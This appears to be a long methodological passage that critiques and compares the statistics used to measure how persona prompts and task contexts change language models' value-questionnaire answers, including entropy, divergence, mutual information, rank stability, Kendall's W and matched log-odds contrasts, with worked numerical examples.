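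Their steerability score compares the personas' answers with the no-persona baseline. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

JSD = H(M) − ½ H(baseline) − ½ H(personas)

M is the average of the two distributions. The score is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Suppose the model always answers 5 at baseline, while half of the personas' answers are 5 and half are 6. M is then 75% answer 5 and 25% answer 6, which gives it an entropy of 0.811. The baseline has an entropy of 0 and the personas' answers have an entropy of 1, for an average of 0.5, so the divergence is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311.

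The table gives the results for the moral foundations, averaged over the seven models and three persona sets. The last column shows the index converted back into bits.

| Value dimension | Inertia Index | Divergence from baseline | Answers in the top two options | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.499 | 0.288 | 90.6% | 1.30 |
| Harm | 0.460 | 0.285 | 88.5% | 1.40 |
| Ingroup | 0.201 | 0.470 | 68.1% | 2.07 |
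| Authority | 0.186 | 0.476 | 66.0% | 2.10 |
| Purity | 0.166 | 0.432 | 61.9% | 2.16 |

An entropy of 1.30 bits is equivalent to an even split over about two and a half options, and 2.16 bits to one over about four and a half. Costa and colleagues later found the same division between the first two dimensions and the other three using susceptibility scores.

On the Inertia Index, the division holds in all seven models. The gap is smallest in Claude 3 Opus, where Harm scored 0.299 and Authority 0.227. Harm and Fairness have the lowest divergence from the baseline on average but not in every model, although Lee and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Fairness diverged more than Ingroup (0.347 against 0.225), and in GPT-3.5 Turbo it diverged more than Purity (0.478 against 0.326). In GPT-4o, Harm diverged slightly more than Authority.

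The two scores are also not independent. When the baseline always gives the same option, the divergence depends only on the share of the personas' answers that match it. It is 0.31 if half match and 0.05 if nine in ten do. A dimension on which most personas repeat the baseline's answer must therefore have both high inertia and low divergence.

The results from the three persona sets correlated at about 0.99 in every model. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern comes from the models and not from the particular personas. The agreement does rule out a fluke of one set, but averages over 200 random personas would agree closely even if the persona strongly affected the answers. For example, if half of all possible personas always answered 1 and the other half always answered 6, a set's average would still fall within 0.35 points of 3.5 about 95% of the time.

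### Effects of religion, ethnicity and sex

An average over random personas can hide a strong effect of one attribute, so Lee and colleagues also compared groups of personas on the PVQ-RR. They used Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Command-R+, a model from the company Cohere that was not among the main seven. Their measure was Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. These are the largest differences they found between any two groups, for five of the values:

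| Value dimension | Religion | Ethnicity | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 1.42 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Stimulation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Conformity | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Universalism | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Power | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The columns are not fully comparable, because taking the largest difference favors attributes with many categories. Religion has eight categories, which make 28 pairs, while sex has only one pair. Each religious category has about 170 answers on Tradition. If neither attribute had an effect, the largest of the 28 religious differences would still average about 0.2, and the single difference between men and women would average about 0.04. These figures assume independent answers. Answers from the same persona probably resemble each other, which would raise both figures. An effect of 1.42 is far too large to be chance, but the 0.32 for Universalism could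 be partly due to the number of comparisons.

The effect on Tradition comes mostly from the difference between religious and non-religious personas. Non-religious personas averaged 2.48, while the seven religious groups ranged from 3.76 for Protestants to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Without the non-religious personas, the largest d would be only about 0.4. One of the Tradition items asks about following the customs of one's family or religion, so a persona's stated religion nearly determines the answer. Lee and colleagues warn that some of the effect may be a stereotype. The published effects have no sign, so they can't show whether religion lowered Stimulation while raising Tradition, as Schwartz's circle of values predicts.

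Still, a d of 1.42 is hard to reconcile with the study's broader claim that models keep consistent value orientations whatever the persona. Lee and colleagues explain the discrepancy by calling models "selectively permeable", meaning that certain persona attributes affect some values but not others. Testing this explanation requires a score that rises when answers depend on the persona, and the Inertia Index doesn't do that.

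### Two cases with the same Inertia Index

Suppose that on one item every persona picks 5 or 6 with equal probability. On another item, half of the personas always pick 1 and the other half always pick 6. Both sets of answers split evenly between two options, so both have an entropy of 1 bit and an Inertia Index of 1 − 1/2.585 = 0.613, even though only the answers to the second item depend on the persona.

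The repair is to divide the entropy in the same way as the variance, into a part within personas and a part between them:

total entropy = average entropy within personas + mutual information

The mutual information between persona and answer is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the persona reduces the uncertainty about the answer. It equals the entropy of all personas' pooled answers minus the average entropy of each persona's repeated answers. In the last row of the table, a less extreme case, half of the personas pick 5 in 80% of their answers and 6 in the rest, and the other half do the reverse.

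| Case | Total entropy | Inertia Index | Entropy within personas | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every persona picks 5 or 6 at random | 1 | 0.613 | 1 | 0 |
| Half always pick 1, half always pick 6 | 1 | 0.613 | 0 | 1 |
| Half lean 80/20 towards 5, half towards 6 | 1 | 0.613 | 0.722 | 0.278 |

Other researchers already use this split for prompts unrelated to personas. *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) splits the uncertainty in a model's recommendations into the mutual information between prompt and ranking, plus the average uncertainty that remains once the prompt is fixed. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) makes a similar split for paraphrases of a question, and measures a model's sensitivity to phrasing as the between-paraphrase fraction of the total uncertainty. With personas in place of paraphrases, this fraction is the entropy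 counterpart of the persona share, and it is 0%, 100% and 28% in the three cases above.

The repair does not work on Lee and colleagues' data because they collected only one answer per persona and item. A single answer always has an entropy of zero, so the calculation would attribute all of the variation to the persona, including variation from coin tosses. A few repeats reduce this bias but do not remove it. In the coin-toss case, where the true mutual information is zero, the average estimate would be 0.5 bits with two repeats per persona and about 0.08 with ten. A researcher can estimate the bias by shuffling the persona labels among the answers and recalculating the mutual information, then subtract the result from the original estimate.

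Costa and colleagues' design suits this purpose better because it has ten repeats in every cell and they published the ratings. If one of the ten ratings in each noisy cell differs from the other nine by one point, their noise figures correspond to a within-persona entropy of about 0.47 bits for DeepSeek V3 and 0.01 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The same confusion appears in a study of more recent models, *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (Saim and Jiang, 2026). Five models played 50 fictional characters in 500 everyday scenarios, where the character could fake an emotion, try to change the emotion before responding, or simply express it. For each scenario, Saim and Jiang calculated the entropy of the 50 characters' choices as a fraction of its maximum, and took a high value as a sign that personality matters. When the characters came with personality ratings by human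 fans, most of the models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, scored between about 0.8 and 0.9 on scenarios about joy, fear and anger. Qwen-3-32B ranged from 0.42 on sadness to 0.70 on disgust.

A model that chose at random would score about 0.98 on this measure and appear to be the most personality-sensitive. Other results in the study show that GPT-5.4, at least, was not choosing at random. It worked on changing the emotion in 98% of scenarios when playing Tuvok, the disciplined Vulcan from *Star Trek: Voyager*, compared with 35% when playing Ava Coleman, the principal in *Abbott Elementary*. So the characters clearly matter, but the entropy scores don't show how much. Ava's choices split almost evenly among the three options, and Saim and Jiang describe characters like her as responsive to the scenario. Repeating each scenario several times would show whether her choices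 depend on the scenario or the model is nearly indifferent among the options when playing her.

### Distance on the scale

Entropy does not depend on the order of the answer options. A split between 5 and 6, which is a mild difference of degree, has the same entropy as a split between 1 and 6, which is total disagreement. Divergence has the same weakness. If the baseline is always 5 and half of the personas switch to 1, the divergence is 0.311, as it was when half of them switched to 6.

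Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoid entropy for ordered scales for this reason. To measure how much human survey respondents disagree, they use a score called dissention, derived from earlier work by Tastle and Wierman:

dissention = −Σ p(k) × log2(1 − |k − μ| / d)

Here μ is the average rating and d is the distance between the ends of the scale, which is 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. In the first case, the average is 5.5 and every answer is half a point away from it, so the dissention is −log2(0.9), or 0.15. In the second, the average is 3.5 and every answer is 2.5 points away, which gives −log2(0.5), or 1.

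Dissention accounts for the distance between answers, but it doesn't distinguish real differences between personas from random variation in their answers. It would also be 1 if every persona picked 1 or 6 at random. It also doesn't divide neatly into parts within and between personas, as entropy and variance do. The simplest control is to split the variance of the same answers used for the entropy split. If the mutual information is high but the variance across personas is small, the personas differ reliably by small steps. For example, a model that always answered 5 for half of the personas and 6 for the other half would have one bit of mutual information, even though most people would consider its answers nearly the same.

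### Differences between the items

Lee and colleagues pooled all the items in a dimension before calculating its entropy, so differences between items count as inconsistency. If every persona gives 6 to three of a dimension's six items and 1 to the other three, the pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit and an index of 0.613 again, even though no answer is random or depends on the persona.

Ratings in the study did differ between items. More than 90% of Claude 3 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's answers to the animal item were in strong agreement. Within Fairness, more than 70% of answers were in agreement that fair treatment should be the first principle of lawmaking, but only about half were in agreement that justice is the most important requirement for a society. Lee and colleagues' charts of individual answers show a horizontal stripe for each item, because a model tended to give the same answer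 whichever persona it was playing. Lee and colleagues rightly present the stripes as evidence of inertia, but if the stripes within a dimension are at different ratings, they also lower its Inertia Index. Purity's low index might partly reflect how different its items are, since they cover chastity, disgusting acts and the approval of God.

When every persona answers every item equally often, the total entropy has three parts:

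total entropy = entropy within cells + information from the item + information from the persona, given the item

A persona study needs the last part, which is the mutual information between persona and answer, calculated for each item separately and then averaged over the dimension. Saim and Jiang deal with the same problem by calculating entropy separately for each scenario. Lee and colleagues could also do this with their existing data. A per-item Inertia Index would show how much of the gap between Fairness and Purity comes from the items, though it still would not separate the effect of the personas from chance.

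### The effect of playing any role at all

The steerability score is also harder to interpret because a persona prompt changes two things at once. In Lee and colleagues' study, the prompt began with "Let's role-play", followed by an instruction to think from the described person's perspective and then the person's attributes. The no-persona baseline had neither the role-play instruction nor the attributes, so a difference between the two conditions could come from either.

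A model answering as an AI system might give the item "I am proud of my country's history" the lowest rating because it has no country, but answer 4 when assigned any human persona. If every persona gives the same 4, the divergence from baseline is 1, the maximum, while the Inertia Index is also 1 and the mutual information is zero. The dimension would then look fully steerable by divergence but fully inert by the other two scores. This could affect the results above, since several Ingroup, Authority and Purity items refer to a country, a family, military service or God, while most of the Harm and Fairness items ask about the treatment of other people. Some of the higher divergence on the first three dimensions may therefore come from answering as a human at all, rather than from differences between personas.

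Divergence can also understate the effect of personas. Suppose the model without a persona answers 1 half the time and 6 half the time, at random. If it always answers 1 with half of the personas and always answers 6 with the other half, the pooled distribution across personas is the same as the distribution without a persona. The divergence is therefore zero, even though the persona decides every answer.

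In Saim and Jiang's experiment on 50 of their scenarios, GPT-5.4 with no persona chose to work on the emotion 68% of the time. This fell to 36.6% when the model was given only a character's name and the title of the show or film, and to 36.9% when it was given only a list of personality ratings with no name. The published percentages for all three options give a divergence from the no-persona answers of about 0.08 for the names and 0.07 for the ratings, but only 0.01 between the names and the ratings. Two very different descriptions therefore moved the model away from its default by nearly the same amount, which is consistent with a general effect of role-play.

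The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of role-play, however, because each percentage pools 50 characters whom the researchers chose to be as different as possible. Their combined answers would spread over the options even if role-play itself had no effect. The experiment lacks a control prompt that tells the model to answer as a person but gives no attributes. The divergence between the bare prompt and this control would measure the effect of role-play, and the divergence between the control and the full personas would measure what the attributes add. Mutual information doesn't need this control because it compares the personas only with one another, and all of them include the instruction to play a role.

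## Stable order with shifting levels: rank and profile measures

Rank-order stability, like mutual information, compares personas only with one another. A researcher scores every persona on one value in two conditions, such as after a chat about chess and after a chat about poetry, and replaces the scores with ranks. If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks is

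ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (N × (N² − 1))

where d is the difference between a persona's two ranks and N is the number of personas. The result is 1 when the order stays the same, −1 when it reverses, and 0 on average when the two orders are unrelated.

Suppose four personas score 4.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0 on Tradition after the chess chat and 6.0, 4.5, 4.0 and 2.5 after the poetry chat, on a scale from 1 to 6. Every score rises by 1.5 points, which takes the average from 2.75, below the middle of the scale, to 4.25, above it. But the order of the personas is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. The correlation between the scores themselves is also 1, since adding a constant does not affect a correlation.

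Profile stability applies the same formula to the values of a single persona, with the number of values in place of N. It also ignores a rise that is the same for every value. The two measures can disagree sharply, as in these invented scores:

| Persona | Benevolence (chess, poetry) | Tradition (chess, poetry) | Power (chess, poetry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 5.2, 5.0 | 4.1, 4.0 | 2.0, 2.2 |
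| Student | 5.0, 5.1 | 4.0, 4.2 | 2.1, 2.0 |
| Soldier | 5.1, 5.2 | 4.2, 4.1 | 2.2, 2.1 |

Every persona puts Benevolence first and Power last after both chats, so profile stability is 1. Rank-order stability is −0.5 on all three values, even though no score moved by more than 0.2.

Low rank-order stability is therefore weak evidence that a value depends on the context. If the persona barely affects the answers, the differences between personas are mostly noise, and the order of the personas changes with each repeat. With single runs, the expected correlation between two repeats of the same experiment equals the persona share, so a persona-invariant dimension should have a correlation close to zero. The dimensions with persona shares of 13% and 81% in the earlier example would have correlations of about 0.13 and 0.81 even if the topic had no effect.

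### Personas in changing conversations

Kovač and colleagues applied both measures from psychology to language models. They tested 21 models from 2023 and early 2024, in the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families, so the results describe older models. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 well-known real people. A second copy of the model played a human user, and the two exchanged a few messages about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The researchers then asked one item from the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, and repeated this separately for every item. For each of the ten values, they correlated the personas' scores between each pair of topics, then averaged the correlations over all pairs and values.

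The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. The two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.15 and 0.20 for the Tolkien characters. Kovač and colleagues compared these results with two studies that followed people over time, in which rank-order stability was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Years of growing up should change a person's values more than a conversation about chess would, so the models did poorly. But the averages do not show how much of the shortfall came from the topic, since some may come from chance or from values on which the personas hardly differed. Repeating the questionnaire after the same topic would give the right comparison.

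Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, while its profile stability stayed high, as in the pattern in the table above. A further analysis confirmed that this happened because the characters drifted towards a similar set of priorities.

In three behavioral tasks, the characters decided how many coins to give a beggar and whether to return a lost bag, and the real people planned how much time to spend on religious practice. The best model's rank-order stability was 0.68 for religion, 0.31 for donations and only 0.16 for the bag. In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on Benevolence gave more coins, but the correlation stayed below 0.3. Part of this weakness comes from the instability, because two noisy measures cannot correlate strongly. If 0.43 and 0.31 are a fair guide to the reliability of Mixtral's questionnaire scores and donations,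 even a perfect underlying link would give a correlation of only √(0.43 × 0.31), or 0.37.

Later models keep personas apart much better. Kovač and several of the same colleagues built the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, which includes models up to spring 2025. On it, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B all score about 0.81. Size does not fully explain the scores, since Qwen3-8B (0.72) scores higher than Qwen3-235B (0.68), and phi-4 scores only 0.10.

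For the leaderboard, the Flowers Team changed the original experiment by creating new personas, giving each one a different topic, and adding contexts of up to 6,000 tokens. Two models have scores from both versions, and both scored lower on the leaderboard. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct dropped from 0.43 with the Tolkien characters to 0.28, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 0.28 to 0.03. An easier test therefore cannot explain the newer models' higher scores.

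### Profile centering and linked values

Centering subtracts a persona's average score from each of its value scores. This removes a general tendency to agree, along with any real increase in how much the persona cares about everything. Centering doesn't affect profile stability, because it subtracts the same amount from all of a persona's values, but it can change rank-order stability, because that amount differs between personas.

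Centering can make unchanged values appear to change, and it can also hide which values a persona affected. Suppose one persona raises Tradition by one point and leaves nine other values of equal weight unchanged, while another leaves Tradition unchanged and lowers the other nine by one point. For both personas, the centered score for Tradition rises by 0.9 and the other centered scores fall by 0.1.

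Centering also changes the correlations between values. If ten values have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation, centering makes each correlation −1/9 (about −0.11), whether it was 0 or 0.8 before. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi found that centered human ratings form a more regular circle than raw ones. A simulation in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* suggests that centering tends to increase bias when the values are positively correlated, although not centering can also cause bias.

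Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested whether the values of simulated people move together as they do in Schwartz's circle. They gave the 57-item questionnaire to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, all from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered it 300 times with each of five kinds of prompt. From the correlations among the 19 values, they drew a map in which strongly correlated values lie close together, then rotated it to match a map based on 53,472 people. The table shows the sum of the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, as a range over models and two temperatures.

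| Prompt | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Short description written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| One value that matters to the person | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The last kind of prompt told the model to answer as a person who, for example, cares about obeying all rules and laws. The model then also gave high scores to neighboring values, and its scores fell with distance around the circle and were lowest on the opposite side. Gemma 2 9B followed this curve less closely than the other models. Centering alone cannot produce such a curve, because it would lower all the other values by the same amount. However, the models saw all 57 items in one session, so they could fit later answers to earlier ones.

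Value dimensions therefore do not move independently. If a persona raises Tradition, Conformity and Security and lowers Stimulation and Self-Direction, a researcher who treats these as five separate findings may be counting one change five times. In simulated populations, though, the values form a circle only approximately. The Flowers Team also measures this fit with an index called stress, on which 0 is perfect, 0.1 is fair and 0.2 is poor. The best model on the leaderboard, Llama 3.3 70B, scores 0.151.

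The results of Rozen and colleagues also show why profile stability needs a baseline. With most prompts, the average order of the values correlated with the human order at above 0.8, even where the map fitted badly. People in most cultures rank Benevolence high and Power low, and so did the models. The profiles of two unrelated personas will therefore resemble each other. We learn little about a persona from a profile stability of 0.8 if its profile correlates at 0.75 with everyone else's. A simple remedy is to subtract the average score across personas on each value before calculating the correlation.

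### Kendall's W and the order of 20 models

With more than two conditions, researchers often use Kendall's W, which summarizes the agreement among several rankings in one number. If m conditions each rank n models without ties, and R is the sum of a model's ranks, then

W = 12 × Σ (R − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n))

Suppose models A, B, C and D rank 1, 2, 3, 4 under one role, 1, 3, 2, 4 under a second, and 2, 1, 3, 4 under a third. The rank sums are 4, 6, 8 and 12, with an average of 7.5. The squared distances from the average add up to 35, so W is 420/540, or 0.78.

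W never falls below 0, and its average for random rankings is 1/m, where m is the number of conditions. A W of 0.5 is therefore the average expected by chance with two conditions, but it shows clear agreement with seven. Converting W to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of conditions, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), removes this problem. In the example, the average correlation is 0.67.

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) used W to test whether the order of 20 models holds when the setting changes. The panel included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and several Russian models. The 224 scenarios combine seven themes, such as family and work, with eight narrow aspects of values and four decision roles, in which the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf, or judges another person's behavior. Each scenario offers two legitimate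 options, and the score is the share of answers at one end of an axis. The two axes run from sacred to secular values and from obedience to emancipation. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

| What changed | Axis | W | W expected by chance | Average rank correlation | Correlation expected if the order were fully stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Emancipative | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
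| Role | Secular | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Theme | Emancipative | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Theme | Secular | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Language | Emancipative | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Language | Secular | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | Emancipative | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | Secular | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The ceilings in the last column are below 1 for roles and themes because each role and theme has its own scenarios, and a different set of scenarios would change the order of the models somewhat even if the role or theme had no effect. Didenko and colleagues estimated these ceilings by randomly reassigning scenarios among the roles or themes.

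The models' order was more stable than chance in every row, but it was far from fixed when the role changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in all four roles on both axes, while gpt-oss-120b, in the middle of the table, ranged from 4th to 18th on the secular axis. A stable order could also come from something other than values. GYROval usually puts the secular or emancipative answer second, so a model that favored the second option would also keep its rank.

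The levels shifted considerably despite a W of 0.74. Averaged over models and both axes, the share of secular or emancipative answers was 80% when the models judged someone else's behavior and 57% when they acted as agents. Across themes, it ranged from 55% for science to 76% for family. Switching to Russian shifted scores by only about 3 or 4 points on average.

Didenko and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity to role as the gap between its highest and lowest scores across the four roles. On the emancipative axis, the gap ranged from 0.07 for DeepSeek v3.2 to 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max, a factor of 6.5. On the secular axis, it ranged from 0.09 for Mistral Medium 3.1 to 0.50 for A-vibe, a factor of 5.3.

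These factors probably exaggerate the differences between models, because each role has only 28 scenarios per axis. If the scenarios were independent draws and a model picked the emancipative option in two thirds of them regardless of role, the highest and lowest of its four averages would still differ by about 0.18. The smallest gaps are well below that, so they may be partly due to chance, and dividing by a very small number gives a large factor. The consistency of Mistral Medium 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more convincing, since their gaps were all at or below 0.12 on both axes. DeepSeek was steady on only one axis and had a gap of 0.36 on the other, the secular axis. Using the same scenarios for all four roles would give a cleaner measure.

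### Trade-offs across writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the model's writing task but not its identity. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and two Llama 3 models compare pairs of outcomes from a set of 50, which included preventing a death in a certain region, receiving a sum of money and avoiding a nuclear war. The models made these comparisons either with no particular task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The researchers used the choices to estimate a utility for every outcome in each condition, with "no change" fixed at zero.

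The ranking of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, yet 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The correlation is high largely because the list runs from curing Alzheimer's disease to mass extinction, and a writing task is unlikely to reverse the order of those two. The ranking was less stable among similar outcomes. For outcomes about human life in different regions, the correlation between the two least similar tasks averaged 0.71 across the models and was only 0.42 in Qwen.

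The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another were even less stable. Trhlik and colleagues define this rate as the ratio of the two utilities. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. Such a change can leave the order intact. For example, if preventing a death has a utility of 2.0 and a sum of money has a utility of 0.5, the rate is four to one. If the money's utility drops to 0.2 in a Reddit post, the rate becomes ten to one, a 2.5-fold change.

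The 2.47 figure compares the two most extreme of five tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the typical shift between two tasks was 1.55-fold. Chance also contributes to the 2.47, because the largest of five noisy ratios exceeds the smallest even when nothing has changed. Trhlik and colleagues measured this kind of background variation in a separate experiment on the country preferences of Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the writing task significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, and paraphrasing the prompt did so in 3 of 30.

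Prompts with no writing task were no more neutral than the rest. Their utilities differed from those in other tasks more than the utilities for news articles, school essays or video scripts did, and only Reddit posts differed more. Persona studies may therefore be wrong to treat the no-persona baseline as the model's real values and every persona as a departure from them.

### From a stable order to a stable core

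Two studies drew opposite conclusions from about the same amount of agreement. In a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues ranked nine models by the emotions and personality traits in their writing. They found an average W of 0.66 over five writing tasks and concluded that the ranking depends on the context. Didenko and colleagues found a W of 0.69 over four roles, with both axes combined, and concluded that the ranking holds across roles. Both figures convert to an average correlation of about 0.58, but Trhlik and colleagues compared theirs with perfect agreement, while Didenko and colleagues compared theirs with chance. The models in the first study also differed very little, typically by 0.3 percentage points, so changes in their rank meant little in practice.

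A correlation also covers only one of the ways in which scores can change. Averaged over personas or models, the squared change between two conditions is exactly

(change in the mean)² + (change in the standard deviation)² + 2 × SD₁ × SD₂ × (1 − r)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions and r is the ordinary correlation between them. In the Tradition example, the total is 1.5² = 2.25, all of it from the first term. For Benevolence in the table of the widow, student and soldier, it is 0.02, all from the last term. The typical change is therefore 1.5 points for the value with a perfect correlation and 0.14 points for the one with a correlation of −0.5.

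A high rank correlation supports claims that compare models or personas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more secular and emancipative answers than GPT-5 in all four of GYROval's roles, which is useful to someone choosing between the two. This consistent ordering does not show that Claude has a fixed level of either value, and Didenko and colleagues reject that reading of their scores.

A highly stable profile supports a claim about a model's priorities, but often a weak one. Preferring a cure for Alzheimer's to a nuclear war in every writing task hardly distinguishes a model from other models or from most people. A stable core would be more informative if it included contested trade-offs, but some of those changed with the task. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, preventing AI self-modification outranked preventing a death in six of seven world regions. When it wrote a video script, this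 was true for two regions, and in the other tasks it was true for none.

GYROval and the writing-task study tested models across settings but did not assign them personas. A model whose values are steady across settings could still change them completely when told to play someone else. Kovač and colleagues did assign personas, but a model scores higher on their rank-order measure when it keeps the personas different. To show that a value stays the same across personas, a researcher has to report how many scale points its average rating moves between them.

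## Matched prompts that change one identity attribute at a time

When two personas differ in several ways, a gap between their ratings doesn't show which difference caused it. In Costa and colleagues' study, the Christmas traditionalist scored over three points higher on Purity than the skeptical statistician. The gap could come from their differences in job, temperament or attitude to custom, or from the different ages and religions the descriptions may suggest.

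Personas assembled at random have the same problem, since any two that Lee and colleagues generated usually differ in nearly everything. Averaging over many such personas can still isolate the effect of one attribute if the researcher draws each attribute independently, because the religious and non-religious groups then contain about the same mix of ages and jobs. Survey researchers call this averaged effect the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over the combinations of the others.

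Such an average can be zero even when religion matters, for example if religion raises a rating for older personas and lowers it for younger ones. It is also noisier than a matched comparison. Suppose the personas' answers vary with a standard deviation of 1 point because of their other attributes and 0.3 points because of chance. Comparing 100 religious personas with 100 unrelated non-religious ones gives a standard error of 0.15 points. Comparing 100 personas with copies that differ only in religion gives 0.04, if religion affects everyone equally. The unmatched comparison would need about 12 times as many personas to be as precise.

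A matched pair is two persona prompts that differ in only one identity attribute. Some studies create these pairs by crossing attributes, which means using every combination of their values. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) combined two genders, three races and two ages into 12 personas, so every woman has a male counterpart of the same race and age. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) crossed age, gender and nationality into eight identities for each prompt, which gives four matched pairs per attribute. Crossing also lets researchers test whether one attribute changes the effect of another, although the first of these studies did not estimate such interactions. But crossing 57 attributes with only two values each would take about 144 quadrillion personas, so a study with that many attributes has to change one at a time.

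### From probabilities to log odds

If an item offers two answers, A and B, the log odds of A under persona P are

z(q, P) = log p(A) − log p(B)

using natural logarithms. The effect of changing one attribute from value v to value u is the difference between two such numbers:

d(q) = z(q, P with u) − z(q, P with v)

The opinion item in this example, "When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women", is one that Zhou and colleagues used. The persona statements and probabilities are invented.

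| Persona statement | Probability of agreeing | Log odds | Difference from the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a practicing Catholic | 0.30 | −0.85 | +1.15 |
| You are a convinced atheist | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.20 |
| You are a regular cyclist | 0.12 | −1.99 | 0 |
| You are a keen gardener | 0.14 | −1.82 | +0.18 |

For the Catholic, the odds of agreeing are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and their logarithm is −0.85. For the atheist, the odds are 0.11 and the log odds are −2.20. The contrast is 1.35, so the Catholic's odds of agreeing are e^1.35, or 3.9, times the atheist's.

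Log odds are most useful near the ends of the scale. Rises from 95% to 99% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first is a contrast of 1.65 in log odds and the second only 0.16. On a dimension like Fairness, where models already score near the top, log odds can therefore show an effect that a rating scale would make too small to notice.

A clear shift in log odds may change hardly any answers, so a reader needs to know both the size of the shift and how often the answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words from male to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the log odds varied across biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so few were close enough to zero for a shift of 0.5 to change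 the answer. The gender swap changed the chosen answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

The method also needs adapting for value questionnaires. With a six-point item, a researcher can compare the combined probability of the three agreeing ratings with that of the three disagreeing ones. If the researcher has to estimate these probabilities from repeated answers, 20 identical answers out of 20 would give infinite log odds. Adding 0.5 to the counts of agreeing and disagreeing answers gives log(20.5/0.5), or 3.7, but that value depends on the number of repeats as much as on the model.

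### Keeping everything else the same

Both prompts in a pair must use the same item and template. Zhou and colleagues start with four worked examples, which are the same for every persona. Their template then gives a one-line persona statement, a situation, two options and an instruction to reply only with A or B. A constant preference for option A adds the same amount to both log odds, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

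Changing only one attribute is harder when the persona has a longer description. The retired widow of 74 who goes to Mass every morning can become a retired widow of 74 who is an atheist. But changing her age to 22 produces a 22-year-old retiree, and the model may react to that unusual combination as well as to the age. The rest of the description can also reveal the original value. In an experiment with full profiles, Zhou and colleagues excluded any profile whose remaining text repeated the attribute they were editing. This left only two usable profiles for one attribute, a person's main priority in life.

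The cyclist and gardener statements in the table are neutral controls, with the same sentence pattern and length as the religious statements but no connection to the item. Compared with the cyclist statement, the Catholic statement raised the log odds by 1.15 and the atheist statement lowered them by 0.20, so the Catholic statement accounts for most of the contrast. The atheist effect is barely larger than the 0.18 shift from the gardener statement, which is irrelevant to the item.

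Without a control edit that leaves identity unchanged, a model's reaction to any edit can be mistaken for a reaction to identity. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Larger edits can also change more answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed about 6% of the answers to one medical question, and paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%. The comparison can therefore understate the effect of identity when the paraphrase alters more text than the identity edit, and overstate it when the paraphrase alters less.

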